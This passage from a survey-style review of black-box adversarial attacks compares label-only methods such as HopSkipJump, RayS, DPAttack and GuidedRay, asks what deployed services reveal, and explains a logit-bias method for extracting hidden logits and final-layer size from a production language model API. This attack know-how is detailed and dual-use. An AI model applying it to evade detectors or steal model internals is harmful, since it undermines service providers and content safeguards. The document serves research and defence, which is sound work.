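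R(x) = k − rank of the target label for image x

With k = 3, "fox" scores 2 in first place, 1 in second and 0 in third. The attacker then averages R over n noisy copies of the image:

Ŝ(x) = (1/n) · Σ R(x + μδᵢ), summed over i = 1 to n

Each δᵢ is a list of random numbers between −1 and 1, and μ sets the strength of the noise. Ilyas and colleagues used 50 copies and set μ to 0.001, about a quarter of a brightness level.

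When the target returns only its top label, k is 1, and R is 0 if that label is "fox". If the top label is anything else, the attacker cannot see the rank of "fox" but can count the answer as −1. Suppose the target labels 30 of the 50 copies "fox", so the average is −0.4. After a small change to the image, it labels 35 of them "fox", and the average rises to −0.3. The attacker now knows that the change helped, even though the label of the image itself is "fox" both times.

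Ilyas and colleagues used this average in place of the score in their gradient estimate. Seeing only the top label and changing each input value by at most 0.05, they made Inception-v3 return a randomly chosen target label 90% of the time on 100 photographs. The attack took a median of 2.7 million queries, about 54 times as many as when the model also returned the top label's score. Most of this increase comes from needing 50 queries to estimate each score.

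Adding noise helps only near the edge of the fox region. If the model labels all 50 copies "fox", a slightly better or worse image will usually give the same result, so the estimated slope is zero. The attack avoids getting stuck because it keeps tightening the limit around the cat photograph, which pushes the image back towards that edge.

### Measuring the distance to the boundary

Cheng and colleagues got a continuous quantity out of labels without adding noise. Instead of searching for an image, their attack searches for a direction, and judges each direction by how far the attacker must go before the label changes:

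g(θ) = the smallest λ > 0 for which the model misclassifies x₀ + λ · θ/‖θ‖

Here x₀ is the original image and θ is the direction. For a targeted attack, the model must return the target label, and an arbitrary wrong label is not enough. The best adversarial example lies on the boundary in the direction θ that minimizes g.

In the two-pixel example, the distance to the boundary is 5 in the direction (3, 4), 3.75 in the direction (4, 3), and 3 in the direction (1, 0). A slight turn changes the distance slightly, even though each query returns only "cat" or "not cat". Cheng and colleagues found that this distance, g, is usually a continuous function of direction even when the classifier's output jumps, as it does for decision trees.

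To measure g for the first time, the attacker moves outwards in equal steps until the label changes, then finds the boundary by binary search within the last step. Later measurements are cheaper because the new direction is close to the old one. The attacker starts from the previous distance, moves in or out by 1% at a time until the boundary lies between two queries, and then uses binary search again. With these values, the attacker can estimate a gradient by finite differences:

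ĝ = [g(θ + βu) − g(θ)] / β · u

This is the same idea as estimating a slope from scores, with the distance g as the score. Each u is a random direction, β is 0.005, and the attacker averages the estimates from 20 directions before turning θ to reduce the distance. Cheng and colleagues proved that if g is smooth, the attack reaches a direction where slight turns barely reduce the distance, in a number of steps that grows at most in proportion to the number of input values. A better direction may exist elsewhere.

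In untargeted attacks on 100 images per dataset, Cheng and colleagues' attack reached smaller distances than the Boundary Attack with fewer queries. On CIFAR-10, it reached an average L2 norm of 0.145 after about 134,000 queries, compared with 0.150 after 220,000 for the Boundary Attack. In targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, the Boundary Attack did better, with a norm of 0.221 compared with 0.237 after about 141,000 queries each. On a decision-tree model that recognised 98% of handwritten digits, Cheng and colleagues' attack needed about 32,000 queries to reach an average norm of 0.55.

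Most of these queries go into binary searches. *Sign-OPT* (2019) avoids many of these searches by checking only whether a turn makes the distance longer or shorter. The attacker goes to the old distance in the new direction and sends one query. If the label is wrong there, the boundary must be closer than before. In the two-pixel example, an attacker who turns slightly from (3, 4) towards (1, 0) and moves out to distance 5 lands beyond the boundary, so the turn shortened the distance. The query doesn't show by how much, but the attacker can add up the signs from many random directions, typically 200, to get a usable gradient.

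### HopSkipJump

The Boundary Attack discards every step that leads back to the correct label. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, observed that these failures contain information too, because they show which way the boundary faces. Their attack, usually called HopSkipJump, repeats three operations:

1. Use binary search between the current image and the original to find a point almost exactly on the boundary.
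2. Send small random variations of that point to the model, and use the labels to estimate the direction that leads most directly into the misclassified region.
3. Jump in that direction, halving the jump until the label is wrong. Then go back to step 1.

The estimate in step 2 is

(1/B) · Σ φ(x + δu_b) · u_b, summed over b = 1 to B

where x is the boundary point, each u_b is a random direction of length 1, and δ is a small distance. The function φ is +1 if the model gets the variation wrong and −1 if it doesn't. A failed variation therefore counts as a vote for the opposite direction.

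In the two-pixel example, a small step from (3, 4) along (0.6, 0.8) raises the first pixel and makes the label wrong, so the attack keeps that direction. A step along (−0.8, 0.6) restores "cat", so the attack reverses it to (0.8, −0.6). The average of the two directions is (0.7, 0.1), about 8 degrees away from the true direction, (1, 0).

The jump then goes away from the original, to about (7.9, 4.7), but the straight line from there back to the original crosses the boundary at about (3, 1.8). One round has therefore reduced the distance to the original from 5 to 3.5, whereas the Boundary Attack's successful iteration reduced it to 4.5.

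Real boundaries are curved and have far more dimensions, so the attack needs many more variations. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright used 100 in the first round and increased the number with the square root of the round. The binary search always stops slightly on the misclassified side, so more than half of the variations tend to come back as +1. The attack subtracts the average from each answer to reduce the resulting error. The first jump is as long as the current distance to the original, and later jumps start out as a smaller fraction of that distance.

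The table shows the median L2 norm for 100 photographs on an ImageNet ResNet-50. "Distance search" is Cheng and colleagues' attack.

| Attack | Untargeted, 1,000 queries | Untargeted, 5,000 | Untargeted, 20,000 | Targeted, 1,000 | Targeted, 5,000 | Targeted, 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 | 87.49 | 82.91 | 40.92 |
| Distance search | 33.60 | 13.91 | 5.26 | 84.38 | 71.83 | 53.78 |
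| HopSkipJump | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 | 71.99 | 38.79 | 10.95 |

With 5,000 queries, HopSkipJump found smaller untargeted changes than either of the other two attacks found with 20,000. Its untargeted norm of 0.84 is a root mean square change of about half a brightness level. Targeted attacks produced much larger changes. After 20,000 queries, HopSkipJump's targeted norm was 10.95, about 11 times the 0.96 that Chen, Jordan and Wainwright give for the white-box Carlini-Wagner attack.

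These results also complicate Cheng and colleagues' claim that their attack beats the Boundary Attack. At 20,000 queries, the Boundary Attack had a smaller median perturbation than their attack in 23 of the 24 combinations of dataset, network, norm and goal that Chen, Jordan and Wainwright tested. The two results don't directly contradict each other, because Cheng and colleagues used larger query budgets and reported averages, which a few difficult images can raise. Which attack is better depends on the query budget and on how researchers set up the attacks.

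### Flat boundaries and sign patterns

Later attacks need fewer queries because they assume more about the boundary's shape. *Curvature Dynamic Black-box Attack* (2025) describes a group of them that treat the boundary as flat. If the boundary is flat, its closest point to the original is where a line from the original meets it at a right angle. Because of that right angle, the point lies on the circle whose diameter joins the original to any known boundary point, so the attacker can search along a semicircle. In the two-pixel example, the circle with its diameter from (0, 0) to (3, 4) passes through (3, 0), the closest boundary point.

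With more than two pixels, the attacker must also choose the plane in which to draw the semicircle. SurFree tries random planes, while CGBA chooses one using an estimate like HopSkipJump's. *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2026) makes this estimate by varying the short code from which an image generator builds a picture, instead of the pixels. Boundary searches also work on data other than images. In *Boundary on the Table* (2025), the attacker changes a record in a table by larger and larger amounts until the label changes, then uses binary search to find the boundary.

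Under an L-infinity limit, the attacker can simplify the search further by moving every value all the way up or down, as Square Attack does. In the two-pixel example, the change (3, 3) has the same L-infinity norm as (3, 0). The attacker then only has to choose a sign for each value and one distance for all of them.

The RayS attack uses this simplification. It begins with a plus sign for every value, which brightens the whole image, and measures the distance to the boundary. It then flips the signs of half the values at a time, then a quarter, then smaller blocks, and keeps each flip that shortens the distance. ADBA saves queries by comparing two flips at the same distance. If only one of them fools the model, the attacker keeps that one without measuring the exact distance for either. *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems* (2026) tests election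 systems with RayS, ADBA and SurFree, and chooses ADBA for its high success rate with very few queries.

*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) improved the starting pattern. Its attack, DPAttack, analyses the original photograph's mix of broad patches and fine detail, and generates a pattern of signs with a similar mix before sending any queries. On ResNet-50, the average distance to the boundary along this pattern was 0.078, compared with 0.518 for the uniform brightening that RayS starts from. DPAttack then flips whole patches that have the same sign, whereas RayS and ADBA cut the image into equal blocks, which often splits such patches.

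The table shows the share of 200 ImageNet photographs on which untargeted attacks fooled ResNet-50, with no input value changing by more than 0.05.

| Attack | 50 queries | 200 queries | 1,000 queries | 3,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 6% | 17.5% | 20.5% | 23% |
| RayS | 16.5% | 51% | 89.5% | 97.5% |
| ADBA | 22.5% | 71% | 93.5% | 99% |
| DPAttack | 55% | 75% | 97.5% | 100% |

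DPAttack has a large advantage at 50 queries, but its lead over ADBA at higher query counts is small for a sample of 200. The success rates for HopSkipJump look too low. When its creators tested it on an ImageNet ResNet-50, the median L-infinity norm of its perturbations was 0.017 after 5,000 queries, so it would have succeeded on more than half of the photographs at a limit of 0.05. Liu, Zhang and colleagues report 21% after the same number of queries. The photographs and implementations differed, but a gap this wide suggests that HopSkipJump performed worse in their test than it can.

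Liu, Zhang and colleagues proved that, with enough queries, RayS's sign flips approach the signs of the true gradient. A label-only attacker can thus make nearly the same change to an input as the white-box fast gradient sign method, without ever estimating a gradient.

Untargeted decision-based attacks under an L-infinity limit no longer need the large number of similar queries, often up to tens of thousands, that *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity* describes as the main drawback of decision-based attacks. On commercial image-labelling services, DPAttack needed only about 10 to 20 queries, while ADBA needed tens or hundreds.

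### Reaching a chosen label

Targeted attacks remain much harder. In *GuidedRay*, Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026) trace much of the difficulty to the start of the attack. Almost any strong change will produce some wrong label, but very few patterns of signs will produce a particular one. On an ImageNet network, they built patterns from photographs of randomly chosen other classes and moved the original image along each pattern. Only 0.5% of the patterns reached the target class at any distance.

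Photographs of the target class gave better patterns. To make the model classify a cat photograph as a fox, the attacker compares it with a fox photograph and assigns a plus to each pixel value that is higher in the fox photograph and a minus to each that is lower. The pattern often fails because it keeps the direction of each difference but discards its size. It still produced the target class 10.1% of the time, about 20 times as often as a pattern from an unrelated class.

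The GuidedRay attack therefore tries many variations of the fox photograph. The attacker rotates, crops or recolours it, or adds noise, then derives a new pattern of signs from each version and tests it with a single query. As soon as one pattern produces the label "fox", the attacker improves it with the block flips from RayS.

With one photograph of the target class and 5,000 queries, GuidedRay succeeded on 81% of CIFAR-10 images at a perturbation limit of 0.03. On ImageNet it succeeded on 40.2%, compared with 35.5% for HopSkipJump and none for the original RayS. The ImageNet limit was 0.2, or 51 of 255 brightness levels. A change that large is easily visible, and the limit is four times the one at which Ilyas and colleagues had reached 90% success with millions of queries. With 30 photographs instead of one, GuidedRay's success rate on ImageNet rose to 77.4% at the same limit and query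 budget.

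## What deployed systems reveal to an attacker

Brendel and colleagues justified label-only attacks partly by claiming that real applications rarely reveal scores. Chen and colleagues, who developed ZOO, thought access to scores was practical. Demontis and colleagues thought the most realistic attacker had no query access at all. All three groups could be right about some systems, because they had very different ones in mind.

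### The systems researchers named and the ones they attacked

The table compares the deployed systems that four papers gave as examples with the commercial systems they attacked.

| Work | Deployed systems named | Commercial systems attacked | What those systems returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papernot and colleagues | Classifiers hosted by another company, vehicles that read traffic signs | Digit classifiers on MetaMind, Amazon and Google | MetaMind: label only. Amazon: probabilities too. Google: not stated |
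| Chen and colleagues | Phone apps that display scores or a ranking | None | – |
| Brendel and colleagues | Autonomous cars, face identification, voice assistants such as Alexa and Cortana | Clarifai's brand and celebrity detectors | Names, with a score for each |
| Ilyas and colleagues | Clarifai's indecent-image detector, Google Cloud Vision, Google Photos | Google Cloud Vision | Up to ten labels, with a score for each |

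MetaMind is the only service in the table known to have returned only a label. Amazon and Clarifai also returned scores, but the researchers ignored them. Their results still show that labels are enough to fool these services, but they are not evidence that services rarely return scores.

Researchers' tests of deployed services are weak evidence that scores are common. Researchers can test only services that accept their images and return readable answers, and companies that sell predictions have a reason to include scores, because customers can use them. Cars and face identification systems are much harder to test. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, a position paper by researchers from universities and security companies, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) complain that real machine learning systems are generally closed to research.

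A service may also reveal more to its customers than those customers reveal to the public. Papernot and colleagues trained their target models through their own accounts, so Amazon returned the probabilities to them as customers. If a bank used such a model to read cheques, Amazon would send the probabilities to the bank, but someone depositing a cheque would see only the amount. Similarly, Google's Cloud Vision returned scores to developers, while Google Photos showed its users labels without scores. The users of an application therefore normally see no more than the provider returns to its developers.

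### The attacks on Clarifai and Google Cloud Vision

Brendel and colleagues attacked two Clarifai models, one that recognises over 500 brands and another that recognises over 10,000 celebrities. They chose photographs with a clearly visible logo or face, cropped them and resized them to 100 × 100 pixels. Clarifai can return several names for one photograph, so they gave the Boundary Attack only the name with the highest score. The attack succeeded if Clarifai returned a different name or none.

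Clarifai's models were harder to fool than VGG-19, which typically required a change of about 0.14 brightness levels out of 255. A few pictures, including ones with the Shell and SAP logos, needed similarly tiny changes, but most needed a root mean square change of about 8 to 26 levels (a mean squared change between 10⁻³ and 10⁻² on a 0-to-1 scale). Brendel and colleagues describe most of the altered pictures as almost indistinguishable from the originals, with slightly noticeable noise in some.

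These changes are similar in size to the 17 to 23 levels that Liu and colleagues needed for untargeted transfer between ImageNet networks. On Clarifai, the Boundary Attack therefore lost most of the precision that had set it apart from transfer attacks. Brendel and colleagues show five pictures for each model but give no success rate or number of queries, so it is unclear how reliable the attack was.

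Ilyas and colleagues attacked Google Cloud Vision, a ready-made model that Google had trained on its own data. Papernot and colleagues had attacked Google's Prediction API, which trained a model on data that the customer uploaded. Cloud Vision had no complete public list of labels, so an attacker could not look up which targets were possible, and the number of labels it returned varied from image to image.

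Cloud Vision's scores weren't probabilities either. For the altered picture of skiers, it returned nine labels, from "dog" at 91% to "glacial landform" at 50%, with scores that add up to 634%. Softmax probabilities add up to 100%, so one class can rise only if others fall. In Cloud Vision, "dog" could apparently rise without "snow" falling, and an attacker could not infer from a lower score for "skiing" that the image was any closer to being labeled "dog".

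The partial-information attack could handle all this. It started from a photograph that Google already labelled "dog", which confirmed that the label existed and gave the attacker a score to follow. The scale of the score mattered little because the attack uses only the signs of the estimated slopes. Doubling every score would have doubled each slope without changing its sign.

The labels for the original picture had not included "dog", and none of the nine labels for the altered one referred to skiing. The altered picture kept the labels "snow", "winter" and "ice", so software that searched for winter scenes would still have found it. The research group labsix, to which Ilyas and colleagues belonged, first described the attack in December 2017. In *Partial Information Attacks on Real-world AI* (2017), the group called it the first targeted attack it knew of on a commercial classifier that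 returns only partial information.

Attacks that succeed on a network researchers run themselves may not succeed on a commercial service. Several papers had reported success rates above 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries. In *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks*, Wu, Rowlands and Wahlstrom (2025) ran attacks directly on cloud services and found them less effective than those papers had reported. They blamed the gap on common mistakes in how researchers evaluate attacks. But some newer attacks, such as DPAttack, work quickly on commercial services.

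### Attacking an autonomous car

Autonomous cars support part of the argument for decision-based attacks. A passer-by can't see the scores that a car's vision system gives a stop sign, which rules out a score-based attack. But to run the Boundary Attack, a decision-based method, the passer-by would have to submit exact pixel values and read the model's decision thousands of times.

An attacker at the roadside can alter a sign but can't directly set the pixel values that a car's camera records. Those values vary with distance, angle and light, and this variation would hide the changes of less than one brightness level that the Boundary Attack makes as it converges. The attacker also can't see the label the model assigns. The car may slow down, but perhaps because of a pedestrian rather than the sign.

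The number of queries would also be an obstacle. If each query required a car to drive past the sign and each pass took a minute, the 10,000 queries in Brendel and colleagues' tiger cat example would take a week without a break. The 1.2 million queries that the attack averaged on ResNet-50 would take more than two years.

A transfer attack suits a roadside attacker better, because they can design the altered sign using a surrogate model and need only one car to pass. The sign still has to fool the car's model when seen through a camera. Papernot and colleagues changed the pixels of their stop sign image directly, and acknowledged that an attacker would have to alter the physical sign, for example with stickers or paint. They also said the danger applied only to cars without failsafes.

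The best argument for taking decision-based attacks seriously is that the attacker may own a copy of the system. Someone who buys a car could remove its vision computer, feed it any image and read the result as often as they like. An altered image that fools this computer should also fool the same software in other cars, provided that the alteration still works when seen through a camera. *SoK* (Suya, Suri et al., 2023), a survey of 164 black-box attacks, describes a similar case in which the model runs on the attacker's own hardware but inside a secure enclave, a protected area of the processor that keeps the weights encrypted. The attacker can then send unlimited queries without seeing the weights.

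An attacker who owns a copy of the system can submit exact inputs without a query limit, but this doesn't favour label-only attacks in particular. An owner who can extract the weights can run a white-box attack. Suya and colleagues suggest that even if an enclave protects the weights, the owner may still see the score for every class, which would allow a score-based attack. The owner needs a label-only attack only if the device hides both the weights and the scores.

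Face identification is a better example of a system that returns only a decision. Suya and colleagues note that a face-recognition tool may report only a match or a mismatch. An attacker can read that answer much more easily than a car's behaviour, but still can't control the exact pixels if they have to stand in front of a camera.

### Whether attackers need small changes

An attacker who can run one of these attacks may have no reason to. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, looked for a real product or service where an attacker would need a change that people can't notice, and found no compelling example. They were criticising research on defences, where they counted well over fifty papers that judged security by resistance to small changes, but the criticism applies equally to attacks that try to keep the change as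 small as possible.

A stop sign is the standard example. An attacker who wants cars to miss one can put a bag over it or knock it over. This takes no knowledge of machine learning, works in any light and fools every model. Designers of autonomous cars already have to plan for missing signs, because signs sometimes blow over in the wind. An attack that alters a cheque so that software reads a larger amount would fail as soon as a bank teller looked at the picture.

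Gilmer and colleagues found other attackers more plausible, but those attackers can make visible changes. People who illegally stream a boxing match can crop the video or film a television screen to get past a copyright filter, and viewers will tolerate the result. Someone posting an intimate picture to harass a person must keep that person recognisable but can alter the background. Spammers and malware authors can write their material from scratch, as long as the advertisement remains readable or the program still works.

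To show how much an attacker gains when the size of the change isn't limited, Gilmer and colleagues attacked Mądry and colleagues' defended digit classifier, which was designed to resist changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. They drew a line across each digit at a random angle, which left the digits readable. They needed a median of six queries to find an error, without access to the weights, architecture or training data. When they instead altered only the background around the digit, the classifier's accuracy fell to 0%. These changes are much larger than 0.3, so they are outside the defence's intended range. But the results show that an attacker with few queries may do better by ignoring the size of the change than by using a more sophisticated search.

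An attacker may not get even six queries. Gilmer and colleagues point out that a social network might ban a user the first time they try to upload a pornographic image. Such an attacker would need an image that evades detection on the first attempt, which favours a transfer attack or a simple trick that has worked elsewhere.

Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of the paper, disagreed with parts of this argument. He defended research on small changes as basic science that might later help security. He also argued that the number of errors a model makes matters less for security than whether attackers can easily find them, repeat them and use them against other models. On that view, the fast gradient sign method matters because it reliably finds errors in most undefended models, and some of those errors transfer.

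### What real attackers do

Apruzzese and colleagues looked for evidence that criminals use these methods. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples. A security company then gave them data from its phishing detector, which uses deep learning to recognise fraudulent copies of websites. In July 2022, the detector returned uncertain results for some 9,000 pages, which experts had to review by hand.

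Most of these pages were unlike anything in the detector's training data. When Apruzzese and colleagues examined a small subset of the others, they found simple tricks that attackers had used for decades. They found no sign that anyone had computed a gradient.

This evidence can miss successful attacks. The researchers looked at pages that the detector was unsure about, so their sample would not have included pages that made it confidently wrong. An incident database can likewise include only attacks that someone noticed and reported. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge this problem, writing that real attackers may compute gradients, "but we cannot prove it (yet)".

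They also argue that the model is only one part of the system an attacker faces. Facebook's spam detector, for example, has four layers that combine machine learning with other methods. The first layers are meant to stop large-scale attacks, including those that send many queries, and few events reach the last layer, where deep learning is most useful. The system combines evidence from several layers and doesn't respond immediately, so a spammer whose post disappears hours later can't tell which layer caught it or whether machine learning was involved.

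Apruzzese and colleagues call such systems "invisible" because attackers may receive no feedback they can use. This hinders both score-based and decision-based attacks, since a hidden or delayed decision can't guide a search. In slides for a talk, Carlini (2021) describes attackers as having limited query access to content filters and almost none to malware detectors. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes a similar point about network intrusion detection systems, which are not designed to answer outsiders' queries. It cites Apruzzese and others as arguing that the most practical attacks on these systems are blind changes, which require neither queries nor knowledge of the model.

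Systems that attackers can't observe give some support to the view that the no-query attacker is the most realistic, since blind changes and transfer attacks both work without queries. But unlike transfer attacks, blind changes don't require a surrogate model. Where an attacker can test inputs, simple trial and error may replace gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) used gradients in its own attack, but suggests that a real attacker might instead change a file at random, measure the effect and keep the best version. That would be a query-based attack similar to local search, which doesn't estimate gradients.

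Skilled people can evade a detector without specialised algorithms. In a 2021 contest, participants had to get phishing pages past a detector whose workings they couldn't see, using as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing.

Published attacks on commercial services are poor evidence of what criminals do, because most were experiments. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews supposedly real-world cases, mainly from a collection kept by the research organisation MITRE. In one category, academics attacked production systems without malice, and it is unclear who would want to use the same attack maliciously. The attack that caused an image of skiers to be labelled as a dog seems to belong in this category.

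### What commercial services return

Image services most often return more than a single label but less than a full set of scores. Suya and colleagues judged in 2023 that most prediction services return scores for only a few of the most likely classes, partly to reduce network traffic. Google's vision service used tens of thousands of labels, and few customers would want a score for each. Clarifai returned at most 200 classes. Large services like these therefore fit neither ZOO's assumption that every score is visible nor Brendel and colleagues' claim that scores are rarely accessible.

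Content moderation is an exception, because a moderation model may have very few classes. Clarifai's indecent-image detector, as Ilyas and colleagues described it in 2018, returned the probability that an image was indecent. With only two classes, that number gives both scores, since a 0.8 probability of "indecent" means a 0.2 probability of "decent". A developer who queried the detector directly therefore had everything a score-based attack needs, while a user of a website that relied on such a detector might have seen only that their picture had been removed.

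Vision-language models return a description of the picture, which is a final decision in Brendel and colleagues' terms but contains more information than a label. An attacker can measure how closely each description matches the intended one, as Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy did in their 2026 tests. This gives the attacker a rough score even if the service returns only text.

Some language model services have also returned numerical scores. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) knew of no commercial service that returned all of these logits, but OpenAI's service returned the log probabilities of the five most likely tokens. Customers could also make the model use a chosen token more or less often by setting a "logit bias",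 a number added to that token's logit.

Together, these two features revealed the hidden scores. Suppose the most likely next token has a logit of 5, and the attacker wants to find the logit of an unlikely token, which is −2. Adding a bias of 10 raises the unlikely token's logit to 8 and brings it into the top five. Its reported log-probability is now 3 higher than that of the originally most likely token. Subtracting the bias of 10 gives −7, the true difference between the two logits. One query can measure four tokens this way, because the comparison token takes the fifth place. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, about the size of GPT-4's, would take 25,000 queries for each prompt.

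Carlini and colleagues used these measurements to recover part of the model itself. The last layer of a language model multiplies a list of h internal numbers by a fixed matrix to produce one logit per token. Because h is much smaller than the vocabulary, after about h prompts each new list of logits is a linear combination of earlier ones. The attacker can find h by seeing when this starts to happen. From the same data, the attacker can also recover the matrix, except for a transformation that they can't determine.

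The method gave h = 1,024 for ada and h = 2,048 for babbage, two older OpenAI models, and recovered their last layers in this form. It also gave the correct h for GPT-3.5 Turbo, but the researchers agreed not to publish that value. Customers had therefore learned something about the inside of a supposedly black-box model, although the researchers saw no immediate practical use for the stolen layer and did not use it to create adversarial examples.

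After Carlini and colleagues disclosed the attack, OpenAI and Google changed their services to prevent it or make it more expensive. The researchers had suggested changes such as removing the logit bias or forbidding customers to combine it with log-probabilities, but they don't specify which ones each company adopted. OpenAI had already stopped giving customers log-probabilities for the tokens in their own prompts in 2023. These restrictions limited what customers could learn from token probabilities, but didn't necessarily end access to them.

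Removing the probabilities would not have been enough to hide the logits. If the service returns only the most likely token but still accepts a bias, the attacker can raise an unlikely token's bias until the model outputs it. In the example above, a bias of 6.9 leaves the output unchanged and a bias of 7.1 changes it, so the two logits must differ by about 7. Label-only attacks on image classifiers use the same binary search to find a decision boundary. The best version of the logit attack took 3.7 queries per logit, compared with a quarter of a query when the service also returned the top five log-probabilities.

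## What the attacker was assumed to know beforehand

In addition to seeing a service's answers, an attacker needs to know what kind of images the model expects, which classes it distinguishes and how the service processes an image before passing it to the model. An attack that depends on such knowledge makes a gray-box assumption, which researchers often left unstated. The two most important assumptions are that the surrogate was trained on the same images as the target and that the target receives exactly the pixels the attacker sends.

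### Assumptions in the founding papers

The table shows what the attacker knew or controlled in four early papers. "Lab" refers to tests on networks that the researchers ran themselves.

| | Papernot and colleagues | Liu and colleagues | Chen and colleagues | Brendel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Not used in the attack, but the researchers had uploaded it themselves | Lab: same ImageNet photographs for surrogate and target. Clarifai: unknown | ZOO: not needed. Surrogate comparison: 150 images from the test set | Not needed |
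| Architecture | Unknown for the hosted models | Lab: three of the five networks were ResNets. Clarifai: unknown | ZOO: not needed. Surrogate comparison: same as the target's | Not needed |
| Label set | The ten digits | Lab: identical. Clarifai: unknown | Every class, with its score | Enough to recognise a wrong answer |
| Input size and preprocessing | 28 × 28 greyscale, as in the training set | Lab: same input size. Clarifai: unknown | Exact pixel values at the network's own input size | Exact pixel values. Clarifai: 100 × 100 crops |
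| Starting images | 100 or 150 digits, 500 or 1,000 traffic signs | Photographs that all five networks labelled correctly | Images that the target labelled correctly | Noise, or one picture that already gets the desired label |
| Tuning on the target | Mostly on a local stand-in | None on Clarifai | Up to nine values of one constant per small image | Step sizes, during the attack |

The choice of starting images is mostly harmless. Liu and colleagues used only photographs that every network already labelled correctly, so the success rate doesn't include mistakes the networks were already making. Such photographs are probably easier than average to classify, so using them is more likely to understate the attack's success than to overstate it. For a targeted attack, Brendel's attacker needs one picture with the desired label. If that label is "fox", an ordinary photograph of a fox will usually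 work.

### Hosted models trained on a public dataset

Papernot and colleagues uploaded 50,000 MNIST digits to MetaMind, which trained a classifier on them and reported its accuracy. They could not see or change the model's design, but they knew that it sorted greyscale digits of 28 by 28 pixels into ten classes. They accept that any attacker needs "some partial knowledge" of a model's inputs and outputs, and much of this is easy to get. For example, someone who wants to fool a cheque reader knows that it reads digits, but may not know at what resolution.

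A more serious doubt is that the attack might have worked only because the seed images resembled MetaMind's training data. The researchers trained the first surrogate starting from 150 digits in the MNIST test set, which MetaMind had not trained on but which came from the same collection as its training data. To check whether this mattered, they drew ten examples of each digit on a laptop trackpad, converted them to the MNIST format and trained a second surrogate starting from those.

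| | 150 MNIST test digits | 100 hand-drawn digits |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate's accuracy at the start | 24.86% | 18.70% |
| After two rounds | 65.38% | 29.79% |
| After four rounds | 80.36% | 40.64% |
| After six rounds | 81.20% | 67.00% |
| Adversarial examples that fooled MetaMind | 84.24% | 78.72% |

The second surrogate, trained from the hand-drawn set, learned much more slowly and ended up 14 percentage points less accurate, but MetaMind misclassified its adversarial examples only 5.5 points less often. Even that gap may exaggerate the value of the MNIST seeds, because there were 50% more of them. After six doublings, the first surrogate had 9,600 labelled images to learn from, while the second had 6,400. At a perturbation limit of 0.2, MetaMind misclassified more of the examples made with the hand-drawn set.

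Liu and colleagues complained that Papernot's attacker controlled the training and test sets. The best reply is that, for digits, the attack doesn't depend on having images from the target's own collection. It does need images of the right kind, since surrogates trained on random noise learned nothing useful. The reply also covers only tasks where an attacker can make or find such images. Anyone can draw a hundred digits in a few minutes. For traffic signs, Papernot and colleagues took their 500 or 1,000 seed images from the test set of the same German collection the target was trained on, and they did not try a homemade set.

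### Knowing the architecture

When Chen and colleagues compared ZOO with surrogate attacks, they gave the surrogate the same architecture as the target. They expected a surrogate with a different architecture to do worse. Using the same architecture therefore favoured the surrogate attacks, so it can't explain ZOO's advantage.

Other choices may have weakened the surrogate. Papernot's best surrogate for digits also used 150 seeds, a matching architecture and a limit of 0.4, but did almost twice as well. Different networks and one fewer round of training may explain part of the gap. ZOO would still have outperformed that surrogate, but by much less.

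Knowing the target's architecture seems to help little in untargeted attacks. It gave Papernot's digit surrogates a moderate advantage, but on ImageNet, Liu and colleagues found no consistent benefit even from using a closely related model. ResNet-50 misclassified 82% of the adversarial images made on ResNet-152 and 79% of those made on ResNet-101, but 83% of those made on VGG-16, which has a quite different design. Architecture probably matters more in targeted attacks, since Liu and colleagues' ensembles did best when they included models closely related to the target.

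### Surrogates that learned from the target's images

According to Kurakin and colleagues, a transfer attacker in 2018 could usually train a surrogate on the target's own dataset or on another drawn from the same distribution. Suya and colleagues, who classified attacks partly by the attacker's data, found that most transfer research gives the attacker this advantage. The advantage is easy to overlook when the attacker downloads a trained network, because the attacker may never handle a training image. The training data still overlaps if both networks were trained on ImageNet.

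In early experiments, attacks transferred between models trained on separate sets of digit images, but the models had still learned the same ten classes.

In *Adversarial Transfer Attacks With Unknown Data and Class Overlap*, Richards, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) questioned the assumption that an attacker who knows nothing about a model would have its exact training data and list of classes. Companies often say what type of model they use, but they rarely publish their labelled data. In one of the paper's examples, a patient seeking drugs might want to fool a hospital system that judges pain from facial expressions. The patient could collect pictures of faces but couldn't query the system, and would have to guess its categories because medicine has many ways of classifying pain. Malware authors have a similar problem, because antivirus products differ greatly in how they group malicious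 programs into families.

To test this, Richards and colleagues trained pairs of networks with the same architecture and varied how much their classes and training images overlapped. With CIFAR-100, for example, each network learned 50 of the 100 classes, and the pair shared anywhere from a few classes to all 50. For the shared classes, the two networks trained on the same images, entirely different images, or a mixture. Every network had the same amount of training data. They attacked one network with 1,000 steps of projected gradient descent, at an L-infinity limit of 0.3, and measured how far the other network's accuracy fell on the shared classes. They ran each combination five times.

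If overlap helps the attacker, success should rise with both kinds of sharing. The table gives the correlations between overlap and success. A correlation of 1 would mean that success rises in a straight line with overlap, and a negative correlation means that success tends to fall as overlap increases.

| Dataset | Success and shared classes | Success and shared images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.66 | −0.43 |
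| Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) | 0.82 | 0.32 |
| CIFAR-100 | −0.31 | 0.81 |
| Mini-ImageNet (a reduced ImageNet with 100 classes) | 0.22 | 0.82 |

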